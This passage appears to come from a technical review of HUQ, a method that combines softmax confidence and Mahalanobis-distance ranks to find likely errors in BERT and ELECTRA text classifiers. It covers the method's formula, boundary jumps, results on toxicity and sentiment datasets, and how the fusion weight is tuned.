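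$$U_{\mathrm{HUQ}}(x) = \begin{cases} R(U_{\mathrm{SR}}(x), D_{\mathrm{ID}}) & \text{if } x \text{ is ID but not AID},\\[2pt] R(U_{\mathrm{SR}}(x), D) & \text{if } x \text{ is AID},\\[2pt] (1-\alpha)\,R(U_{\mathrm{MD}}(x), D) + \alpha\,R(U_{\mathrm{SR}}(x), D) & \text{if } x \text{ is not ID}. \end{cases}$$

The ranks in this formula have to be counts. If $D_{\mathrm{ID}}$ has 100 texts, a text ranked 40th in it scores 40, however many texts the full reference set holds. Dividing each rank by the length of its own list would turn this score into 0.4, the same as rank 400 in a list of 1,000, and lose the effect of using a shorter list. Dividing every score by the size of the full set is safe because it doesn't change their order.

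Both thresholds are percentiles of the training scores. If $\delta_{\min}$ is set at 10%, the most familiar 10% of training texts have an MD at or below it. The paper describes $\delta_{\max}$ as the lowest SR within the top γ% of training texts, but it tries values of γ between 90% and 100%. Under that description, nearly every familiar text would be ambiguous, so these values only make sense as ordinary percentiles, where a setting of 95% leaves the top 5% above the threshold.

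### The reasons for the three cases

If an ID text has very little epistemic uncertainty, its total uncertainty is almost all aleatoric under the Bayesian decomposition described earlier, so SR can stand in for the total. Vazhentsev and colleagues also consider predictions on ID texts the most trustworthy, unless SR is high. Ranking these texts only against each other keeps their scores low, because no rank can exceed the length of the list.

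AID texts are familiar but lie near the boundary between classes. Vazhentsev and colleagues regard them as the most error-prone texts. HUQ scores them by the rank of their SR in the whole reference set, which puts them near the top of the uncertainty ranking. It leaves out MD because a low MD would lower the score of a text whose class is highly uncertain.

Outside the ID region, the rule uses both scores. Vazhentsev and colleagues argue that a classifier generalises beyond its training data, so its softmax scores are still somewhat informative there. They expect the best weighting of the two scores to depend on how good the softmax classifier is and how many training texts it had.

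Averaging the two ranks outside the ID region is compatible with DDU, which ignores softmax on inputs that resemble nothing in the training data, because the two methods set very different thresholds for familiarity. DDU treats about 99% of its training inputs as familiar. HUQ tries values of $\delta_{\min}$ only up to 20%, so at least 80% of its training texts fall outside the ID region. Most of those are ordinary texts on which softmax should work reasonably well.

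The warning still applies to the most distant texts. HUQ uses the same α for a text just outside the ID region and for one more distant than anything in the reference set, although there is less reason to rely on softmax as distance grows. Tuning α on validation texts mostly finds a value that works for ordinary texts, which are the majority.

### A worked example

Suppose a reference set has 1,000 texts, with $\delta_{\min}$ at 10%, $\delta_{\max}$ at 95% and α = 0.5. For simplicity, suppose also that the thresholds fall at the same percentiles in the reference set as in the training set. Then 100 reference texts are ID, and a text needs a softmax rank above 950 to count as ambiguous. The last column of the table shows the plain average of the two ranks for comparison.

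| Post | Density rank | Softmax rank | Region | HUQ score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reply | 50 | 400 | ID | about 40 | 225 |
| Sarcastic jibe in familiar words | 50 | 970 | AID | 970 | 510 |
| Clear insult in new slang | 900 | 300 | not ID | 600 | 600 |
| Sarcastic jibe in new slang | 800 | 960 | not ID | 880 | 880 |

HUQ differs from the plain average only for the two familiar posts. It lowers the score of the routine reply and raises that of the familiar jibe.

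The figure of 40 is based on the assumption that SR is distributed the same way among familiar texts as among all texts, so that 40 of the 100 ID texts have an SR no higher than the reply's. In practice, familiar texts probably have lower SRs than average, so more than 40 would meet this condition and the reply's score would be higher, though never above 100.

AID texts may also be rare. If a text is equally far from two class centres, its distance from each is at least half the distance between them. MD is a squared distance, so the text's MD is at least a quarter of the squared distance between the centres. In the earlier two-feature example, all eight training posts had an MD of exactly 2, while a post midway between the classes had an MD of 4.5. That post was as ambiguous as a post can be, but it could not count as ID under any threshold taken from the training scores. The AID case will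 therefore matter most for tasks whose classes overlap in feature space. On ToxiGen, Jigsaw and ImplicitHate, three of the toxicity datasets, Vazhentsev and colleagues found no clear boundary between neutral and toxic texts in a two-dimensional map of the features.

### Jumps at the boundaries

HUQ's score changes abruptly where the formula changes. For example, a post with a softmax rank of 400 is ID at density rank 100 and scores about 40. At density rank 101 it is no longer ID, and its score is (101 + 400)/2, or about 250.

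The number of texts a jump passes matters more than its size, and is easy to estimate if the two ranks are independent. In that case, about 95 of the 100 ID texts are not ambiguous, and all of them score below 250, as do about 80 texts outside the region. The post therefore moves from about 40th to about 175th among 1,000 texts. It stays among the more confident predictions, and a filter that defers 10% of posts would keep it before or after the jump.

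The jump at $\delta_{\max}$ is much larger. An ID text with a softmax rank of 950 scores at most 100, while one with a rank of 951 scores 951. Under the same assumption, the first would be about 100th and the second about 990th. The filter would therefore accept the first and defer the second, even though their class probabilities may be almost identical.

For ambiguous texts, the jump at $\delta_{\min}$ goes in the wrong direction. A text with a softmax rank of 970 scores 970 at density rank 100 but 535 at density rank 101. It is slightly less familiar and no less ambiguous at rank 101, yet it drops from about 995th to about 560th. HUQ's score can therefore fall when one of its inputs rises, which never happens with a plain rank average.

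The fall also affects texts well beyond the boundary. Outside the ID region, the average is lower than the softmax rank whenever the density rank is lower than the softmax rank. In the table, the jibe in new slang scores 880 and the jibe in familiar words scores 970, although the slang jibe is far less familiar and about equally ambiguous. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues later identified this flaw, and HUQ-2 replaces the regions with a smooth formula.

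With these numbers, the flaw would seldom change a decision. If the ranks are independent, a score of 880 still places the slang jibe about 966th, so a filter that defers 5% of posts would send both jibes to a moderator. The consequences are worse at middling density ranks. A text with a density rank of 500 and a softmax rank of 970 scores 735 and places about 855th. A filter that defers 10% would accept it automatically while deferring a more familiar text that is equally ambiguous.

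HUQ helped on some examples from the 2023 experiments and hurt on others. Each value below is the share of test texts with a lower score.

| Text | Prediction | SR | MD | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw: abuse that calls someone a moron | Toxic; dataset label is neutral | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| ToxiGen: a group succeeds because it works harder "than us" | Toxic; dataset label is neutral | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
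| Jigsaw: a polite note about moving comments | Neutral, correct | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| ParaDetox: a profane remark about voting Green | Toxic, correct | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Vazhentsev and colleagues use the first text to show the benefit of treating familiar texts separately. Its MD was below $\delta_{\min}$, so HUQ used SR alone and kept the score high. The text must have counted as AID, because the other ID formula would have ranked it much lower. But the comment is plainly abusive, so the classifier was probably right and the dataset label wrong. Such a case may still be worth reviewing by hand, but it is weak evidence that the rule finds the classifier's own mistakes.

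The second and third texts were not ID, and averaging lowered the scores of both. This helped with the polite note, which the classifier had labelled correctly, but hurt with the sentence about working harder. A filter deferring 20% of texts would catch that sentence using SR but miss it using HUQ.

For the profane remark, $\delta_{\min}$ was 0, so HUQ averaged the two ranks and gave a correct prediction a moderate score. With $\delta_{\min}$ at 20%, the same remark would probably have been ID. It would then have ranked near the top if $\delta_{\max}$ was below its SR and near the bottom if $\delta_{\max}$ was above it.

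A jump in the score at a boundary is justified if the risk of error also changes sharply there, but the method doesn't ensure this. Vazhentsev and colleagues choose the thresholds by their results on validation data, which should rule out the most damaging placements but cannot make the score change gradually.

### Limiting cases

With $\delta_{\min} = 0$, the ID region is empty, so there are no AID texts. (Strictly, a threshold equal to the lowest training score can still leave a text or two in the region.) HUQ then reduces to the plain weighted average of ranks, and $\delta_{\max}$ has no effect. Tuning set $\delta_{\min}$ to 0 on some of the datasets, so part of the evidence for HUQ is evidence for the plain average.

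At the other extreme, with $\delta_{\min} = 100\%$, every text counts as ID if none lies further out than all the training texts. The smaller list is then the whole reference set, so both ID formulas give the same rank and HUQ orders texts exactly as SR does. The experiments did not include this setting.

With $\delta_{\max} = 100\%$, no text counts as AID unless its SR exceeds every score used to set the threshold. In the worked example, an ID text on which the classifier is split evenly would score at most 100 of 1,000. It would rank about 105th, so a filter would defer nearly 900 other texts first, which defeats the purpose of a method for ambiguous tasks. The setting does no harm when $\delta_{\min}$ is also 0, and little when familiar texts are rarely ambiguous, but with a larger ID region it can give low uncertainty ranks to the errors that SR is best at finding. Such errors also add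 more to the area under the risk-coverage curve. In the formula from the previous section, an error at 105th place has a weight of about 2.3, compared with about 0.6 at the middle position, where a plain average would put it.

HUQ is closest to DDU when α = 0. Texts outside the ID region then get their density rank, which is at least 101 in the example, so they all come after the unambiguous ID texts. A single score orders the texts within each region, and only the AID texts are mixed in with those outside the ID region. The main remaining difference from DDU is the position of the threshold.

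Setting α = 1 removes MD from the average, but MD still determines which texts are ID. Familiar, unambiguous texts move to the bottom of the order, and the others keep their softmax rank. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that this version did better than SR alone on ToxiGen, which is some evidence that the regions themselves provide useful information. However, they report that the thresholds had less influence than α across the datasets.

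At least one later study, Khallaf and Sharoff's *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), uses the name HUQ for the version without regions. Its "HUQ-MD" is the weighted average of the two ranks for every sentence, with no thresholds. The study tested uncertainty scores on a classifier that separates simple sentences from complex ones in five languages. In English, a random error had a 73% chance of scoring above a random correct prediction under HUQ-MD, compared with 72% under MD and 70% under SR. In Arabic, HUQ-MD and MD both reached 67%, and SR reached 64%. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so they are little evidence that the plain average beats MD on this task, and no evidence about the regions.

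## How well HUQ finds errors in toxicity, sentiment and topic classification

Khallaf and Sharoff tested only the plain average of ranks, so the main evidence for the full HUQ rule comes from the 2023 experiments by Vazhentsev and colleagues. They compared HUQ with softmax response (SR), Mahalanobis distance (MD) and several other scores on eight datasets: five on toxicity, two on sentiment and one on discussion topics. Tests on medical texts came later, with HUQ-2.

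### Datasets and models

The classifiers were BERT and ELECTRA, pre-trained language models with about 110 million parameters each. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained each model five times on each dataset, with a different random seed each time. The accuracies below come from their search for good training settings, in which they held out a fifth of the training texts for validation.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training texts | Share sampled for training | ELECTRA accuracy |
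|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | Toxicity | 2 | 39,500 | 20% | 97.2% |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity, mostly implicit | 2 | 9,000 | All | 85.8% |
| Jigsaw | Toxicity | 2 | 159,600 | 10% | 96.7% |
| Twitter | Hate and offensive language | 3 | 24,800 | All | 97.6% |
| ImplicitHate | Hate speech, mostly implicit | 3 | 21,500 | 10% | 70.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Topic | 20 | 11,300 | All | 89.7% |
| SST-5 | Sentiment | 5 | 8,500 | All | 58.5% |
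| Amazon | Sentiment of product reviews | 5 | 207,400 | 10% | 73.6% |

The sampling saved computing time but left some classifiers with little training data. On ImplicitHate, they were trained on only about 2,000 texts. With all the data, they would probably make fewer errors, and perhaps different kinds of errors, so the balance between SR and MD could change.

The Twitter dataset had no test set, so Vazhentsev and colleagues built one from posts on which the annotators disagreed strongly. These posts are ambiguous and hard to classify, so they don't represent ordinary posts. The accuracy of 97.6% is a poor guide to how the classifier does on this test set.

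### HUQ-MD against SR and MD

HUQ-MD is HUQ with MD as its density score. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve (AUC-RC, lower is better) on six of the datasets, as a mean and deviation over the five seeds. The last column shows how much lower HUQ-MD's area is, in percent, than that of the better of its two inputs. A negative value means HUQ-MD did worse.

| Model | Dataset | SR | MD | HUQ-MD | Reduction |
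|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | ParaDetox | 27.17 ± 4.95 | 11.82 ± 1.79 | 11.27 ± 2.27 | 4.7% |
| ELECTRA | ToxiGen | 70.97 ± 6.07 | 66.24 ± 6.97 | 63.69 ± 5.50 | 3.8% |
| ELECTRA | Twitter | 887.1 ± 16.9 | 912.9 ± 27.6 | 878.3 ± 16.3 | 1.0% |
| ELECTRA | 20 Newsgroups | 433.4 ± 33.4 | 436.3 ± 31.6 | 383.2 ± 34.3 | 11.6% |
| ELECTRA | SST-5 | 446.1 ± 4.6 | 458.8 ± 11.7 | 433.8 ± 4.8 | 2.8% |
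| ELECTRA | Amazon | 3,529 ± 62 | 4,693 ± 249 | 3,551 ± 57 | −0.6% |
| BERT | ParaDetox | 21.83 ± 5.02 | 10.39 ± 0.97 | 9.71 ± 1.37 | 6.5% |
| BERT | ToxiGen | 76.36 ± 3.84 | 74.49 ± 4.66 | 74.33 ± 2.64 | 0.2% |
| BERT | Twitter | 896.7 ± 10.9 | 932.5 ± 26.0 | 896.3 ± 22.7 | 0.05% |
| BERT | 20 Newsgroups | 342.6 ± 25.9 | 322.7 ± 12.0 | 302.4 ± 23.6 | 6.3% |
| BERT | SST-5 | 495.3 ± 21.4 | 460.7 ± 9.7 | 464.6 ± 11.1 | −0.9% |
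| BERT | Amazon | 4,050 ± 42 | 5,097 ± 336 | 4,051 ± 68 | −0.02% |

Jigsaw and ImplicitHate are not shown. HUQ-MD beat both of its inputs on Jigsaw with each model. On ImplicitHate, it beat both with BERT but lost to SR with ELECTRA. Overall, it beat both inputs in six of eight cases with each model, and Vazhentsev and colleagues describe these improvements as significant.

Most of HUQ's twelve wins are too small to be convincing individually. With BERT on ToxiGen, the means differ by 0.16, while the deviations are 2.64 for HUQ-MD and 4.66 for MD. Moving a single error from 100th to 117th place in the uncertainty ranking would change the area by the same 0.16. On Twitter, BERT's gain is 0.41, with deviations of 11 and 23. Only ELECTRA's wins on 20 Newsgroups and SST-5 are larger than the deviations of both scores being compared.

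However, the deviations may make the differences between the three scores look less reliable than they are. All three scores rank the predictions of the same five networks, and a seed that produces a less accurate classifier tends to raise all three areas together. The paper reports neither the differences within each seed nor a statistical test.

HUQ-MD beat both of its inputs in twelve of the 16 comparisons. If it were no better or worse than they are, it would come first in about five. The comparisons aren't independent, though, since both models use the same datasets. The typical gain is modest, with a median reduction of about 2.6% across all 16.

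The paper's own percentages are slightly larger because they are relative to HUQ's area instead of the baseline's. On 20 Newsgroups with ELECTRA, HUQ reduces the area by 50.2, from 433.4 to 383.2. That is 11.6% of the SR baseline, but the paper reports 13.0%, which is close to 50.2 divided by 383.2. For BERT on ParaDetox, the paper reports a 7.0% reduction, which is 6.5% when measured against the MD baseline.

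### Where the gains come from

On ParaDetox, HUQ-MD has less than half the area of SR, but so does MD alone. With ELECTRA, switching from SR to MD accounts for about 97% of the improvement, and combining the two adds the rest. On 20 Newsgroups, SR and MD are almost equally good with ELECTRA, and HUQ-MD is clearly better than either, so the two scores must detect different errors.

On the roughly 7,500 test texts of 20 Newsgroups, the error rate among kept predictions, averaged over all coverage levels, falls from about 5.8% with SR to 5.1% with HUQ-MD. This is the clearest evidence in the experiments for combining MD with SR.

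The gain on SST-5 is probably real, because ELECTRA's deviations there are small, but it is less useful than the difference of 12.3 suggests. With about 1,100 test texts, the average error rate among kept predictions is still 39% with HUQ-MD, compared with 41% with SR. The classifier was wrong on about 41% of its held-out training texts. If its test error rate is similar, none of these scores does much better than abstaining at random. Neighbouring labels such as "negative" and "very negative" are hard to tell apart, and an uncertainty score cannot easily identify errors if the classifier is unsure of nearly every prediction.

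Combining two scores that perform about equally well does not guarantee a gain. On ImplicitHate with ELECTRA, SR has an area of 380 and MD 386, a near-tie like the one on 20 Newsgroups, but HUQ-MD also has an area of 386. Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that HUQ fails on some datasets because the training and test texts differ greatly.

HUQ may be most useful for avoiding a bad choice between SR and MD, since a team setting up a new filter would not know in advance which is better. Across the 16 comparisons, SR has the lower area in eight and MD in the other eight, and the gap can be large. MD's area on Amazon is 33% above SR's with ELECTRA, while SR's area on ParaDetox is more than twice MD's. HUQ-MD is never more than 1.6% worse than the better of the two.

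Part of this protection comes from tuning. With an empty in-distribution region, HUQ gives the same order as MD at α = 0 and as SR at α = 1. The tuning grid included both settings, so HUQ could always fall back on either input. If HUQ does worse than one of them, the setting chosen on validation data did not carry over to the test data. A team could get much of the same protection by using the validation data to choose between SR and MD. The paper doesn't report how well that would work, but it could hardly have matched the hybrid on 20 Newsgroups.

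### Choosing the density score

HUQ can also use RDE or DDU instead of MD. Both fit a separate covariance to each class. The next table gives ELECTRA's areas, with the density score alone before each arrow and HUQ using that score after it.

| Dataset | SR | MD → HUQ-MD | DDU → HUQ-DDU | RDE → HUQ-RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.8 → 11.3 | 15.3 → 14.6 | 9.0 → 8.9 |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 66.2 → 63.7 | 76.3 → 63.9 | 63.2 → 63.4 |
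| Jigsaw | 112 | 101 → 95 | 171 → 110 | 93 → 92 |
| Twitter | 887 | 913 → 878 | 915 → 870 | 1,066 → 905 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 433 | 436 → 383 | 398 → 371 | 432 → 366 |
| Amazon | 3,529 | 4,693 → 3,551 | 4,711 → 3,514 | 5,759 → 3,533 |

With ELECTRA, HUQ-DDU is the most consistent at beating its own inputs, outperforming both DDU and SR on all eight datasets. With BERT, it outperforms both on five. HUQ-RDE outperforms both of its inputs on four datasets with ELECTRA and six with BERT.

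Counting wins in this way favours weak density scores, because they are easier to improve on. RDE is already strong on ParaDetox, ToxiGen and Jigsaw, so HUQ has little room to improve on it. With BERT on ParaDetox, RDE and HUQ-RDE have the same mean and deviation, 8.55 ± 1.83. But HUQ-RDE has the best area of the three hybrids in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, compared with four for HUQ-DDU and two for HUQ-MD.

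Vazhentsev and colleagues cite a 5.0% improvement for HUQ-RDE on ToxiGen with BERT as an example of a large gain. That is roughly its gain over SR, whose area is 76.36. RDE alone lowers the area to 72.68, and HUQ-RDE lowers it only slightly further, to 72.60.

The density scores differ less inside HUQ than alone. On Amazon, their areas range from 4,693 to 5,759 alone but only from 3,514 to 3,551 inside HUQ, because most of HUQ's performance there comes from SR. On ToxiGen, a spread of 13 points shrinks to half a point. The exception is ParaDetox, where SR is weak, so a good density score still matters.

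SR can also compensate for a density score that performs badly. With BERT on Jigsaw, DDU has an area of 224, about three times SR's 73, and a deviation of 73 across seeds. HUQ-DDU reduces the area to 74. This is 2.2% worse than SR, which is HUQ's largest loss to the better of its two inputs in all 48 comparisons. HUQ won 35 of them, lost 12 and tied one.

### Why a covariance for each class might matter

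Vazhentsev and colleagues say RDE is strong because its separate covariances suit it to identifying the boundaries between classes. To see how this could work, suppose there is one feature and two classes of equal size. Harmless posts centre on 0 with a variance of 1, and toxic posts centre on 8 with a variance of 9. The shared variance is then 5.

One new post lies at 2.5, between the classes, and another at 12, on the far side of the toxic class. If both classes are Gaussian, the post at 2.5 is almost equally likely to belong to either, and the post at 12 is certainly toxic. With the shared variance, the squared distance to the nearest centre is 1.25 for the post at 2.5 and 3.2 for the post at 12, so MD wrongly rates the clear post as more uncertain than the ambiguous one. With separate variances, the squared distances are 3.4 and 1.8. The post at 2.5 is now unusual for either class, because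 harmless posts rarely lie that far from their centre.

This can only help if the classes have different spreads. It is also hard to reconcile with DDU's results. DDU also uses separate covariances, but it does much worse than MD on Jigsaw and, with ELECTRA, on ToxiGen.

The explanation may lie in how RDE estimates its covariances. Yoo and colleagues tested the parts of RDE separately on the task it was designed for, detecting maliciously altered texts. For BERT on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, they measured the chance that an altered text scores as less familiar than a normal one. Under one common attack, this was 79.8% with ordinary covariances on the raw features, 86.3% after compressing the features to 100 dimensions, and 87.7% after also reducing the effect of outliers. Compression gave most of the gain. Detecting altered texts is a different task from finding a classifier's ordinary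 mistakes, but an unstable covariance matrix would harm both.

20 Newsgroups has about 565 training texts per class, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for 768 features, so DDU needs some numerical correction to work there. Yet DDU is the best single density score on that dataset with both models. The experiments did not vary the covariance alone, so they cannot show why one density score beats another.

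### Using entropy instead of SR

Entropy can replace SR as HUQ's softmax score. The change makes almost no difference on the two-class datasets and little on most of the others. With ELECTRA on 20 Newsgroups, HUQ-MD has an area of 383.2 with SR and 383.8 with entropy.

SST-5 is the only dataset for which Vazhentsev and colleagues report a significant difference. With ELECTRA, replacing SR with entropy raises the area of HUQ-MD from 433.8 to 444.5 and removes most of its gain over SR alone, so one of the two clearest wins for HUQ-MD depends on using SR. With BERT, the two versions are practically equal, at 464.6 and 464.9. The difference of 10.7 with ELECTRA is surprisingly large, because SR and entropy differ by only 2.6 when used on their own. Tuning may have produced different thresholds or weights for the two versions.

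### Deep ensembles, SelectiveNet and computing cost

A deep ensemble trains several networks and averages their predictions. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained and stored five, which increased classification time by about 400%. They report an increase of less than 5% for HUQ-MD. In their charts, when the best of the three HUQ hybrids is picked separately for each dataset, it is ahead of the ensemble on ParaDetox, 20 Newsgroups and SST-5, and usually second to it elsewhere. On ImplicitHate and Amazon, only the ensemble confidently beat SR. They also tried SelectiveNet, a network trained to choose which inputs to reject at a coverage fixed in advance. It did worse than SR on all three datasets they tested it on. On ToxiGen, with 70% of texts kept, an average of 101 errors remained with SelectiveNet and 60 with SR. SelectiveNet also needs a new network for every coverage level, so a site that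 wanted to defer more posts during a busy week would have to train another one.

The 5% figure slightly understates the overhead. In the paper's timing table, HUQ-MD took between 3% and 5% longer than SR on four datasets and between 5% and 8% longer on three. On 20 Newsgroups the time rose from 18.6 to 22.1 seconds, or 19%. Almost all of the overhead comes from MD, which must measure the distance to every class centre. 20 Newsgroups has 20 classes, which probably explains the larger increase.

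Khallaf and Sharoff measured a much larger gap in their own code, where SR took 1.6 seconds per test fold and MD and HUQ-MD each took 5.8. Their MD code may extract the features in a separate step instead of reusing those from the classification. HUQ-MD was still much faster than Monte Carlo dropout, which took 21 seconds with 20 passes through the network.

### Three texts and their scores

The paper's example texts show how fusion can help with single predictions. Each score below is given as the share of test texts that scored lower.

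| Text | Prediction | SR | MD | HUQ-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: a degrading joke about the word "Ebola" | Offensive; dataset label is toxic | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| ToxiGen: an ethnic joke about cross-country running | Neutral; dataset label is toxic | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| ToxiGen: a complaint that the American taxpayer pays for everything | Neutral, correct | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.66 |

The classifier was fairly confident about the Ebola joke, but MD raised the joke's hybrid score well above its SR score. A filter using HUQ-MD would still have to defer about a third of all posts before this one reached a moderator, compared with 70% for a filter using SR. Few moderation teams could benefit from this improvement.

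Fusion cannot fix the score for the complaint about taxpayers. The classifier labelled the complaint correctly, yet it scores above the median on SR (0.53) and near the top on MD (0.91). A weighted average of the two lies between those values for any α. Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that HUQ cannot correct a score when both of its inputs are wrong.

The ethnic joke has almost the same scores as the complaint, although the classifier got the joke wrong. With a plain weighted average, the moderators would see the joke before the harmless complaint only if α were above 0.2.

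## The fusion weight and how much it matters

The fusion weight α affects the order of two texts only if softmax response (SR) and Mahalanobis distance (MD) disagree about which is more uncertain. Suppose text A has a density rank of 900 and a softmax rank of 300, and text B has a density rank of 400 and a softmax rank of 700. Their fused scores are

$$S_A = 900(1-\alpha) + 300\alpha = 900 - 600\alpha, \qquad S_B = 400(1-\alpha) + 700\alpha = 400 + 300\alpha.$$

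A counts as more uncertain when $900 - 600\alpha > 400 + 300\alpha$, which means when α is below 5/9, or about 0.56. In general, if one text is ahead by $\Delta_d$ density ranks and the other by $\Delta_s$ softmax ranks, their order flips at

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\Delta_d}{\Delta_d + \Delta_s}.$$

In the example, A is ahead by 500 density ranks and B by 400 softmax ranks. If one text were ahead on both scores, it would stay ahead at every α strictly between 0 and 1.

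Flipping the order of two predictions often doesn't change the results. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AUC-RC) depends only on where the errors fall in the order, so it stays the same if both predictions are correct or both are wrong.

If the two ranks are independent, the scores order half of all pairs differently. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 then reverses the combined order of about 13% of those pairs, and raising it to 0.9 instead reverses about 43%. Correlation between the scores reduces the number of pairs they disagree on. In Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 experiment, feature distance and softmax confidence had a rank correlation of about 0.39. If the dependence is Gaussian, the scores would disagree on about 37% of pairs at that correlation, and on about 10% at a correlation of 0.95.

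The weight matters little when two scores rank predictions almost identically, as SR and entropy do. Their rank correlation in that experiment rounds to 1.000. A randomly chosen error had a 92.30% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen correct prediction under SR, 92.33% under entropy and 92.35% under a fitted combination of the two.

A lower correlation gives α more influence, but fusion may still not help, because the disagreements may be mostly noise. A change that greatly improves a density score on its own can also add little once the score is combined with softmax. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) found this in image classifiers. Measuring how unusual an image was for its predicted class, instead of for the whole training set, improved error detection by 5.6 percentage points when the distance was used alone. The advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when the distance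 was fused with softmax confidence, because softmax already contained most of the same information.

### What the best weight depends on

A simplified model helps to explain where the best α lies. Suppose both scores have Gaussian distributions with the same spread. Wrong predictions score higher than correct ones by $a$ standard deviations on the softmax score and by $b$ on the density score. If the correlation between the scores is $\rho$ among both correct and wrong predictions, the weight that best separates the two groups is

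$$\alpha_{\text{best}} = \frac{a - \rho b}{(a+b)(1-\rho)}.$$

This formula comes from linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two groups with a weighted sum. Ranks are not Gaussian, so the formula is only a rough guide to rank fusion. It gives a weight of 0.5 when the two scores are equally strong, whatever their correlation. When $b$ is no larger than $\rho a$, the density score should get no weight.

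The table shows the separation that the fused score achieves with $a = 1$ and $\rho = 0.4$.

| α | Equally strong scores ($b = 1$) | Weaker density score ($b = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the two scores are equally strong, any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 gives most of the available gain, so careful tuning is hardly necessary. With the weaker density score, the best weight is about 0.79, but it improves on softmax alone by only 2%, and equal weights do worse than softmax alone.

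Existing theory does not offer a better way to choose the weight. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, show that a weighted sum of two optimal scores is itself optimal if the features of correct and wrong predictions follow a particular pair of distributions. But those distributions depend on the weight, and the result holds for any weight, so it cannot be used to choose one. In practice, they recommend balancing the sizes of the two scores so that neither dominates. Ranking already does this because both sets of ranks cover the same range, and the equivalent choice is α = 0.5. That weights the scores equally even if one is much better at finding errors.

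### How the HUQ experiments tuned the weight

Vazhentsev and colleagues hold out 20% of the training texts and search a grid for the combination of α, $\delta_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$ that gives the lowest AUC-RC on those texts. The grid has 11 values of α (0 to 1 in steps of 0.1), five of $\delta_{\min}$ and three of $\delta_{\max}$. They repeat the search for each of the five random seeds, so the results for one dataset can come from five different settings.

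This makes 165 combinations but only 143 different rules, since $\delta_{\max}$ has no effect when $\delta_{\min}$ is 0. The search takes little compute because the classifier has to compute SR and MD only once per text. Trying another combination only requires ranking and averaging the stored scores again.

The paper prints the $\delta_{\min}$ values as 0%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.15% and 0.2%, and the $\delta_{\max}$ values as 0.9%, 0.95% and 1.0%. These are almost certainly fractions with misplaced percent signs, so 0.2% means 20% and 0.9% means 90%. The plot axes support this reading, since they run from 0 to 0.30 for $\delta_{\min}$ and from 0.80 to 1.00 for $\delta_{\max}$.

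The plots also show chosen thresholds that are not on the grid, such as 0.07, 0.12 and 0.19 for $\delta_{\min}$ and 0.96 and 0.97 for $\delta_{\max}$. The plotted experiments probably used a finer search than the one described.

The paper's description of the tuning also leaves it unclear which network supplied the scores for tuning HUQ. The final classifiers were trained on all the training texts, including the 20% earlier used as validation data to choose the training settings. If a final classifier supplied the scores, it had already seen the "held-out" texts in training and would make unusually few errors on them. If a separate network supplied them, the chosen weight had to carry over to a slightly different model.

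Shin and Kim tune only one number, the weight given to softmax. They split their validation images in half, choose the weight on one half and check it on the other. They do this for five random splits and average the results. With a single weight, there is less room to overfit the validation data than with three settings and 143 possible rules.

### Chosen weights and the shape of the curves

For each dataset, Vazhentsev and colleagues plot how ELECTRA's test AUC-RC changes with α while the thresholds stay fixed. Two more sets of plots vary $\delta_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$, each with its own fixed α. The second column of the table compares the AUC-RC of MD and SR, averaged over the five seeds, and a negative number means that MD is better.

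| Dataset | MD's area relative to SR's | Chosen α | $\delta_{\min}$ in the same plot | α in the two threshold plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | −56% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| ToxiGen | −7% | 0.5 | 12% | 0.5, 0.6 |
| Jigsaw | −10% | 0.3 | 15% | 0.3, 0.5 |
| Twitter | +3% | 0.5 | 5% | 0.5, 0.4 |
| ImplicitHate | +2% | 0.7 | 19% | 1.0, 0.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | +1% | 0.5 | 7% | 0.5, 0.5 |
| SST-5 | +3% | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6, 0.5 |
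| Amazon | +33% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9, 0.9 |

The weights mostly follow the relative strength of the two scores. MD is by far the weakest on Amazon, where it gets only a tenth of the weight. On 20 Newsgroups, the two scores nearly tie and get equal weight. ParaDetox is more surprising, because SR gets 40% of the weight despite having more than twice MD's area. A few very confident mistakes can account for much of SR's large area. A moderate weight on MD may be enough to move those mistakes out of the most trusted predictions, while SR still helps with the other predictions.

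Plots for the same dataset probably differ because they come from different seeds. On SST-5, for example, the chosen α is 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5. This variation is expected if the curve is nearly flat around its minimum, because small chance differences in the held-out texts then determine which grid value is chosen.

On seven of the eight datasets, the curve is lowest at a weight strictly between 0 and 1, so a mixture beats either score alone. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that the weight chosen on validation data is close to this minimum. On the eighth dataset, ImplicitHate, the best weight is presumably 1, since SR is the better score there, but the tuned weight was 0.7 in the run shown. This may help explain why HUQ-MD did worse than SR on that dataset.

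The curves differ more in height than in the position of their minimum. On Twitter, ImplicitHate and SST-5, the plotted range of areas, including the reference lines for SR and MD, is only about 5%. It is roughly 10% to 15% on ToxiGen, Jigsaw and 20 Newsgroups and about 30% on Amazon. On ParaDetox, the highest area is more than twice the lowest. A poor choice of α is therefore a minor problem on some datasets and a serious one on others.

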